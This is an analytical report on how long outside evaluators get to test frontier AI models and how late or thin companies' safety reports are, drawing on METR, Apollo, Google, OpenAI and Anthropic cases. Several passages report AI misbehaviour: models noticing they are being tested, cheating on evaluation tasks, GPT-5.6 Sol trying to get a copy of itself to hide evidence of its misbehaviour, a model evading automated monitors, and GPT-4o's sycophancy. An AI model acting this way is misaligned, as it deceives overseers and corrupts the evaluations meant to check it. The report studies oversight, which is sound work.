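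The gap matters most for the newest models. METR lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September 2026, but none of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship that month. The missing entry doesn't prove that METR never tested Astra, because the list also omits Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's safety report for those two models cites testing by METR.

### Less than a week, or three

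METR had two or three weeks with o3, but the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week. The simplest explanation is that the newspaper's sources were from outside METR. Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs, the American and British institutes and OpenAI's own staff also tested o3. OpenAI's safety report gives a duration only for METR's testing.

Testers may also have started counting at different points. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and later the launch candidates, and METR spent its 15 days on the early checkpoints. A tester who saved its main evaluation for a launch candidate could have had only a few days with it, even after weeks with earlier checkpoints.

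METR's figure shows that not every tester had only "days", though it doesn't refute the newspaper's report. METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5 two months earlier, but still thought the time was short.

### What evaluators can do in a week

Anthropic wrote that the UK institute and Apollo Research sent their findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 "on fairly short notice". In the institute's test scenarios, the model remarked unprompted that it was in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo found that the model deceived people less often than the models it was compared with, but mentioned being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for an earlier Claude model. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

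A week was therefore enough to run existing tests and notice a problem, but not to measure how much the problem distorted the results. That requires new tests that the model can't easily distinguish from real use.

Four months later, Apollo had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's safety report, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected that developing the experiments would take "a significant amount of time" and gave no formal assessment. This is the clearest case in the table of a short window limiting outside testing. Anthropic released the model without an assessment from an evaluator it had asked for one.

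A two-week evaluation period can include much less usable testing time. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Except for results on the early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice. METR therefore had about two days of usable testing before its preliminary report, and it could rerun its tests only because they already existed.

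### How limited elicitation changes a score

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its report shows how much the estimate depends on work that a rushed tester would skip.

METR used its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, for its main result. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which METR suspects suits a different kind of work, the estimate fell below one hour. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator without time to build or adapt a scaffold could have reported less than half of what the model can do.

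METR also read failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which needed tools that the model didn't have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR notes that checking only failures can only raise a score.

Other checks lowered the estimate. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 by hand. Counting those as failures cut the estimate by about an hour. An evaluator who skipped this check for lack of time would have overstated the model's ability, so a short testing window can cause false alarms as well as missed dangers.

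In a made-up example of how such errors add up, a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks under good conditions, and its developer has promised extra protections for any model that completes 50. On the first run, a broken tool spoils 10 of the 60, the scaffold stops the model too early on 15, and the model refuses 5, so it scores 30. Repairing the tool takes a day and brings the score to 40. Rewriting the scaffold takes another week and brings it to 55, and using a version of the model without refusals brings it to 60. Testers who have three days will report 40, and the developer will release the model without the extra protections. Errors can also cause a false alarm. A weaker model that can complete 45 tasks but tricks the grading program on 10 others will score 55 until somebody reads the transcripts.

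By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how cheating was counted. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. More days with the model would have helped METR only if it had used them to rebuild the tasks or design ones that were harder to cheat on.

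### The case against longer windows

Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce the staff time needed for longer testing by following shared standards, which leave fewer terms to negotiate with each evaluator, and by appointing one person to handle the evaluators' requests. Neither measure shortens the delay to the release, during which the developer may lose its lead over a competitor.

The objection that a model changes during a long testing window also has some merit, since METR's first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was out of date after three days. But Anthropic compared the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the snapshots it had shared, and found no significant differences on the questions that it or the evaluators had studied. If that is typical, evaluators could start several weeks earlier on an unfinished model, use the time to build scaffolds and new tests, and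 repeat the automated tests on the final version. However, Anthropic made this comparison itself, and it covers only one model.

### Whether deeper access can replace time

METR doesn't think that more days would be enough. In its report on o3, it wrote that capability testing before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, this is because tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances. Safety may also require tests during development and checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides what it can do. METR added in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that some risks can arise before a model is public, when only the developer's staff are using it. A longer wait before release doesn't address those risks, so METR tried to estimate what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months.

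A company that is short of time can still give evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues define three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model, but they see its written reasoning and can use versions that don't refuse requests. The middle level also lets them train the model further and see the probabilities behind its answers, and the highest lets them examine its internal workings. All three levels assume evaluators get at least 20 business days, the period given in the European Union's code of practice. Almost every window in the table is too short for any level. GPT-5's may be long enough, if METR kept its access until release day.

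Deeper access can partly offset a lack of time because it lets evaluators learn more from each run. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, an evaluator who makes only five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing no successes. With thirty attempts, the chance falls to about 4%. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives each possible next word can sometimes estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works better for a short answer than for a task with hundreds of steps.

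METR's experience with GPT-5 supports the case for giving evaluators more access. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that more access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. But GPT-5 also had the longest testing window in the table, so it is hard to separate the effect of more access from that of more time.

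These assurances depend on the developer's honesty. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it hadn't suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these answers were true and did not verify them independently. A false answer could undermine the whole assessment, although a company would take a considerable risk by giving one in writing.

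For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also shared records of incidents that occurred while its staff used the model for real work, which can bring out behaviour that an evaluator's artificial tasks don't. In some incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It warned that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade monitoring, and that checking this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

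Evaluators can therefore learn things from reasoning, assurances and incident records that they would not learn from extra days of questioning, but these materials don't give them time to write a new test. Charnock and colleagues say that the different kinds of access "do not appear to be substitutable", and that additional information is less useful in a short window because evaluators can't get through it.

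Evaluators can avoid the deadline by reviewing the evidence after release. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, and METR published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model came out. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, the company supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Such a review can go much deeper than a week of testing, but it comes too late to affect the release.

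### Who controls the access and the text

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to give METR access to their models in these cases. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that depends on a company for early access to its next model has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the current one.

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve both reports. METR says both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. Lucas Sato of METR said much the same about GPT-5, where METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on its interim report.

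METR acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Under such a right, the more private information a company shares, the more of the resulting report it can block. Evaluators who only put questions to a model learn less, but they can publish their findings once the model is public.

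METR's public remarks about its limited time with o3 don't seem to have harmed its relationship with OpenAI, which gave it longer and deeper access to GPT-5 within four months. But METR is one of the best-known organisations in the field, and a smaller evaluator might not want to risk making similar remarks.

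## Safety reports published after release or not at all

Late and missing safety reports are better documented than short testing windows because the dates are public, but they are weaker evidence of how long a company spent testing.

### Publication lags from 2024 to 2026

Several of the dates below come from a TIME article published on 29 August 2025. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) covers the April 2025 releases. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the dates of three companies' reports ("ChemBio" is short for chemical and biological). The rows for OpenAI's "Pro" models come from *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Parv Mahajan and a co-author, 2026), where "SOTA" means state of the art.

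The date for GPT-4o is an inference from OpenAI's report, which describes red teaming that continued until late June 2024. OpenAI must therefore have published the report more than five weeks after the model's first release. A dash means the source does not give the detail or the column does not apply.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Publication lag | Company's explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
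| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | After late June 2024 | More than 5 weeks | – | miclchen |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | – | 22 days | Said it had tested rigorously | TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Release was "experimental" | TIME |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | 8 days at most | – | Nolan and Kahn |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" | Kahn and Nolan |
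| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 days | – | Reed and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 days | – | Reed and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025 | – | – | TIME |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 days | – | TIME, miclchen |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | None | – | – | Mahajan |
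| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 days | – | Mahajan |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | None | – | – | Mahajan |

In four of the twelve rows, the company published its report on the day of release, so companies can publish on time when they plan to. The table can't show how often they do, because journalists and critics write about missing reports and have little reason to mention ones published on time.

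The table's only 2026 entries are OpenAI models. Mahajan's post uses scores from the system cards for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so both cards were out by then, but it doesn't say when they were published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of AI companies, notes that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But a framework doesn't report how a particular model did on its tests.

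Grok 4 is the least certain entry. TIME reported at the end of August 2025 that xAI had not yet published a safety report for the model. TIME gave no explanation from the company, and the row doesn't show whether a report came later.

A report can also be published on time but contain little information. Meta published its model card for Llama 4 quickly, but AI safety researchers criticized it as short and vague. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a 22-page technical report, apparently from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that contains nothing on safety evaluations. A developer that publishes such a report on release day has no publication lag, but outsiders learn nothing from it about the model's risks.

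### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. It claimed the model beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no safety report. Within days, Google made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. According to TIME's account of the interview, she said that Google used such releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when it launched the production version. A Google spokesperson had given Nolan and Kahn a similar explanation the day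 before, but did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

Google published a model card on 16 April, the day it relabelled the model a "preview". The campaign group PauseAI, which organised protests over the case, considers the earlier and relabelled versions essentially the same. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* notes that the card did not mention outside testing. The card was six pages long according to Fortune and eight according to TIME, with only a brief section on safety tests.

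On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave results for specific evaluations. The company concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The Future of Life Institute counted about eight pages on the most severe risks, two on other safety evaluations and half a page on external evaluations. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

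Nolan (2025) writes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a longer report followed in late June. Reed and colleagues date the version they studied to 27 June, 94 days after release. PauseAI found that none of the reports up to then named the outside testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

Google had previously been more open about outside testing. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute. Its technical report for Gemini 1.5 Pro, as quoted by miclchen, says that outside testers had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks".

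#### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Nolan reports that they asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. They also asked it to name each model's outside testers and give exact testing dates. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

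A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that UK AISI had received it only after the release on 25 March.

The reply is accurate if the UK institute tested the model at any time, but many readers would take it to mean that the testing came before release. TIME does not give dates for the other three groups' testing, so the institute's late access doesn't show that they were late too.

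PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of one Seoul commitment, to assess a model's risks before deployment, and the letter of another, to explain how outsiders take part in the assessment. The first charge is weak because a company can assess a model on time and publish the results late, and the commitment to consider external evaluations applies only "as appropriate". The second charge is stronger because Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about the UK institute in April, and did so only in August, after 60 parliamentarians had complained. But that commitment has no deadline, so Google could argue that it met the commitment, even if five months late.

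Google's critics believed two other promises covered the release. Nolan and Kahn thought the White House commitments almost certainly applied to the model. They also pointed to an October 2023 code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, under which Google promised to report publicly on its advanced systems' capabilities and limitations.

### Whether a late report means late testing

Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two possible explanations for why the Gemini model card was late and short on detail. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users.

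Readers can't tell from the lag alone whether a company finished its safety tests before release. Suppose two companies each release a model on 25 March and publish the safety report on 16 April. One finished its tests on 20 March and took nearly four weeks to write and approve the report. The other finished its tests on 12 April and wrote the report in four days. Both reports came out 22 days after release, but the second company released its model 18 days before it finished testing.

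Dated test records would settle the question if they showed which checkpoint Google tested, when each evaluation ended and when the people who approved the release saw the results. If the tests behind the detailed results in the April update ended before 25 March, Google withheld those results. If they ended in April, Bankston's first explanation is right. Google could prove which results it had at release, without publishing them early, by giving a government institute a copy that day. Emails about why the card was late would also help, but only someone inside the company could supply them.

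The public evidence favours the second explanation for Google's own tests. Doshi and the spokesperson both said the company had tested the model before release, and a false claim would have been a considerable risk because an employee could contradict it. Doshi also described a policy of publishing at the production launch, but Google published the first card while the model was still a preview. All free users had the model by then, so a rule of waiting until everyone had access doesn't explain the delay either.

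Another possibility is that Google had finished its tests but not the document. Writing up results, removing details that would help an attacker and getting legal approval all take time, and a team working towards a launch date may leave them until last. That would be a failure of planning, and readers could infer little from it about the tests themselves.

The UK institute could not have finished its outside testing before 25 March because it did not yet have the model. Both of Bankston's explanations may therefore be partly right. Google may have finished its own tests by the release, when at least one outside test had not yet begun.

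A safety report published on time does not show that testing was unhurried. OpenAI published its o3 report on the day of release, yet some testers told the Financial Times that they had less than a week for their safety checks. Rewarding punctuality alone could even shorten testing, if a company keeps its launch date and stops testing earlier to finish the report in time.

OpenAI's release of Deep Research is consistent with either explanation. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before release, but it published the safety report 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's.

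### "Preview", "experimental" and "frontier"

Much of the dispute over Gemini was about which date counted as its release. Google published the model card 22 days late if the release was the first day of public access. The card was on time if the release was on 16 April, when the model became a preview, and early if only the final version counts, because Google had not yet released that version.

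Companies have a reasonable case for treating a preview differently from a final version. They can limit how many people use it and how much, watch what those people do, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Kahn and Nolan reported that users of the Gemini preview faced some limits. The model will also change before the final version, so a report on the preview may soon be out of date.

This argument holds only if the release is small, and Google's was not. Someone looking for help with a weapon could use the experimental model as easily as a finished one. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, compared the practice to a car maker asking the public for feedback on when the brakes fail. A more useful rule would be based on how many people can use the model and under what safeguards, because a company can label a model however it likes.

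Google said it would publish its more detailed safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model.

#### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many benchmarks.

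OpenAI's position makes some sense. If a company has tested a stronger model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker one is unlikely to introduce a new danger, and safety staff can better spend their time elsewhere. But a model that scores lower on many benchmarks may still score higher on others, and its safeguards may be worse. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had marginally crossed into medium risk for persuasion. As Kahn and Nolan point out, without a report the public can't know whether GPT-4.1 crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not.

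The White House commitments almost certainly called for a report on GPT-4.1 if the "current" frontier means the frontier in July 2023, but not if it means the frontier on the day the model was released. Under the second reading, a developer could release a stronger model first and then publish no report on a cheaper one that far more people use.

#### "Pro" versions

The most recent dispute is about what counts as a "model". On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and GPT-5.4 Pro without one. Pro costs much more than Thinking and takes much longer to answer. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Pro scored 83.3%, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

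Mahajan and a co-author meant to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Thinking but accidentally spent $6,000 running them on GPT-5.2 Pro, which did surprisingly well. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare with theirs, they found no system card for the Pro version. They initially described GPT-5.4 Pro as the world's best model and said it had been released without public safety evaluations.

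Readers objected, and the authors added a prominent correction. A Pro version is probably the same underlying model with a scaffold that tries a problem several times and selects the best attempt. OpenAI had not published separate system cards for Pro versions since at least o3-pro, in 2025. One commenter thought the company reasoned that a model must be safe even when a malicious user adds a scaffold if it is to be released, so testing the underlying model covers both versions.

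That reasoning holds only if the testers built a scaffold at least as good as OpenAI's own. OpenAI has acknowledged that the difference can matter. According to its GPT-5 system card, as quoted in Mahajan's post, the company also ran its biological evaluations on the Pro version because parallel attempts can raise scores and the ordinary version was already near the company's "High" threshold. OpenAI may have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results. The authors doubted that it had run a full set of tests but offered no direct evidence.

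They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI filters dangerous requests. They objected that outsiders had lost a measurement of what the best available system could do. They proposed that a team of one to three people run a standard set of tests on any major model released without a proper report. Such a team could fill gaps in the public record within days, but people would already be using the model.

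### What a report should state about time

A safety report's publication date is a poor guide to testing time, but a company could state in the report how long it had for testing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard they published in August after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover what a safety report should contain about tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge.

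One criterion is whether a report says how long the relevant teams had to consider the test results before deployment. A report gets partial credit for any statement about this and full credit for a rough figure, such as a range of dates, a number of days or an amount of staff time. McCaslin and colleagues argue that test results are hard to interpret and that allowing only hours or days to consider them is a sign of hurried risk management. They cite the press reports about OpenAI as examples.

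In their model answer, a fictional company completes its evaluations by 23 December 2024. The evaluation team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, then sends its recommendation to the company's leaders, who release the model on 25 January. From these dates, a reader can work out that the company had all its results 33 days before release and that its leaders had ten days to consider the recommendation. A similar paragraph in Google's first model card would have largely answered Bankston's question.

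The criterion measures the time for weighing results, not the time for testing. A company could test for three months and leave its safety board one afternoon to read the findings. The standard covers testing effort only in part. For instance, it gives credit for describing how rigorously testers tried to get around a model's safeguards, which may include the hours spent.

STREAM also grades how well a company reports its testing, not how good the testing was. A company that wrote "our team had three hours" would get full credit. This makes sense for a reporting standard, because penalizing short testing times would encourage companies to omit them, but readers would still have to judge whether three hours was enough.

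#### How recent reports compare

There is little evidence on how many safety reports meet the criterion on time. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. At least one of the three reports fully met eight of 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. In discussing the gaps, Reed and colleagues mainly cite the lack of example questions, of details about elicitation, and of a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. They don't single out the criterion on time, and nobody appears to have published a similar count for later reports.

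The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so it would be unfair to treat the gaps as violations. The researchers also made subjective judgments, which they sent to the companies for comment before finalising. Overall, they thought reports had become more detailed over time.

Safety reports sometimes include the number of days spent on testing, but usually only for outside evaluators. The passages that miclchen collected give access times for evaluators such as METR, but none gives the time that the developer's own staff had to weigh the results. Since miclchen was looking for information on outside evaluators' access, this is only weak evidence that companies leave out how long their own staff had.

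SecureBio's rules for its own reports go further than STREAM. It promises to disclose how long it had access to a model and, if the time or other resources were insufficient, how that probably affected its judgment of the risk. Developers could adopt the same rule for their internal teams, although an employee may find it harder than an outsider to write that the company allowed too little time.

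#### What punctual reports can leave out

Reed and colleagues also found problems with the contents of safety reports. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but anyone relying on the report at launch would have missed the improvement.

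Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed that the model was somewhat better than the last one but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

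## What the companies' own documents admit

Companies have sometimes disclosed problems with their own testing. Such an admission is usually stronger evidence of a problem than an anonymous account, because a company has little reason to invent a fact that makes it look bad. The company's explanation of the problem, and its assurance that it caused no harm, call for more caution.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

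On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a model update. It runs automated tests of the model's abilities and chat behaviour. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talk with the model to judge how it feels to use, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Separate safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly cover direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and measures how they respond.

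None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

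OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few subjective remarks. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. As part of the update, OpenAI had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so sycophantic answers were likely to score well there too. The expert testers judged the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

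OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

#### Whether OpenAI overrode a warning

This is the clearest case so far of a company releasing a model despite its testers' reservations, because OpenAI itself confirms that testers had doubts before the release and that it weighed them in its decision. For the original GPT-4o launch, the report of a plea for more time comes from one anonymous source.

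It does not show that a launch date overrode a warning, though. OpenAI mentions no deadline and says it went ahead because of the favourable user results. The warning was also vague. A tester who says a model feels slightly off isn't necessarily asking anyone to stop the launch.

Another week might still have helped if OpenAI had used it to ask the testers what bothered them and write a test for it. Just running the A/B test for longer would probably have produced more good ratings. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone asked for the extra week.

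OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was subjective and the A/B test looked good. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating false information) mostly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. The volunteer phase could lengthen testing, but OpenAI did not set a minimum length for it. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether a tester's unease has stopped a launch since then.

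A few days earlier, OpenAI had published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the expert testers. The software developer Simon Willison, who had criticised that post as "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to the report that engineers write after a service failure (Willison, 2025). Anyone who had read only the first post could have concluded that nobody at OpenAI noticed anything wrong before the release. A company's failure to mention testers' objections in its account of a launch is therefore poor evidence that there were none.

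### Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported that a review of its first year under the policy had found a "small number of instances" in which it had not met the policy's full letter. In one, it completed a set of evaluations three days later than scheduled. It also had not been clear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder evaluations, the provisional tests named in the policy.

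Anthropic also acknowledged some weaknesses in elicitation, saying its testers might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This may be the more important admission, since a test that finishes three days late may still be sound.

Anthropic said that all these lapses posed minimal risk because it had used the three days to improve the evaluations, the tests it substituted for the placeholders were more accurate, and the results still put its models well below the policy's thresholds. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was judging its own work. Its testers took longer than planned, whereas most press reports describe testing that was cut short.

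Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policies more flexible. The updated policy replaced the requirement to use tests specified in advance with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This reasoning is sensible, but the change also makes a breach harder to find, because outsiders can check whether a company ran a named test by a set date more easily than whether its argument was good enough.

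### Claude Opus 4.6 and time pressure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic writes there that its staff, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively through the coding tool Claude Code to debug the software that was testing it. They also used the model to analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic warns that a model with harmful goals could tamper with the software meant to measure its abilities.

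The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believes that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped to repair some of the tests used to look for those goals. But Anthropic also had evidence from other sources, including records of how the model behaved when staff used it for real work, studies of its internal workings and tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

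The same system card reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being detected by automated monitors. This makes tampering harder to rule out, though it doesn't prove intent to deceive.

A more ordinary danger doesn't require the model to have hidden goals. Suppose a test keeps crashing and an engineer asks the model to fix it. The model changes the grading code and stops the crash, but the program now marks some correct answers as wrong. An engineer with ten other broken tests to fix might not have time to read the change and notice the error. Anthropic expects this pressure to grow. It writes that while development timelines "remain compressed", teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It says it is monitoring the problem and developing ways to reduce it.

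Anthropic does not say in this passage how many days its testers had or what they would have done with more. It describes the safety evaluation as its most comprehensive yet, but the testers could still have been short of time, since a longer list of tests is harder to finish by a given date. Anthropic also avoided one problem that critics had found at OpenAI, because the results in its card come from the released version except where noted. For catastrophic risks, the company counted the highest score that any checkpoint achieved.

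Some of the difficulty had little to do with time. One of the policy's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 did so well on the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on the judgement of its staff. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could do such a job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it might already be close with a sufficiently powerful scaffold, the software built around a model. In one test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

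Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for any model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When it released Opus 4.6, it had prepared that model's report but planned to publish it shortly afterwards.

In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the testing time was too short. He thought he would probably have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, but he wasn't entirely sure. He also quoted Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who objected to Claude models doing so much of the evaluation and considered Anthropic's reasons for ruling out the higher risk level flimsy. Their criticism relies heavily on facts that Anthropic chose to publish.

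### Why the most candid company can look the worst

A company can report a late evaluation only if it has a schedule and checks its own compliance. Three of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR studied had published no rule on when to run evaluations. Internal checks are uncommon. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also 0%, while Anthropic got 75%.

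So it may not be a coincidence that Anthropic also disclosed lapses in following its own policy. These disclosures don't show that it tests more hurriedly than its competitors. They also give other companies a reason to say less, since critics can quote a frank safety report against the company that published it more easily than a vague one.

Admissions may also serve a company's interests. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update when millions of users could already see the fault, so it had little to gain by denying it. Anthropic argues that safety requires action across the industry, and its remarks about compressed timelines support that argument. These motives may affect which facts a company chooses to admit, but they do not make the admitted facts less credible.

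### OpenAI's clause about competitors

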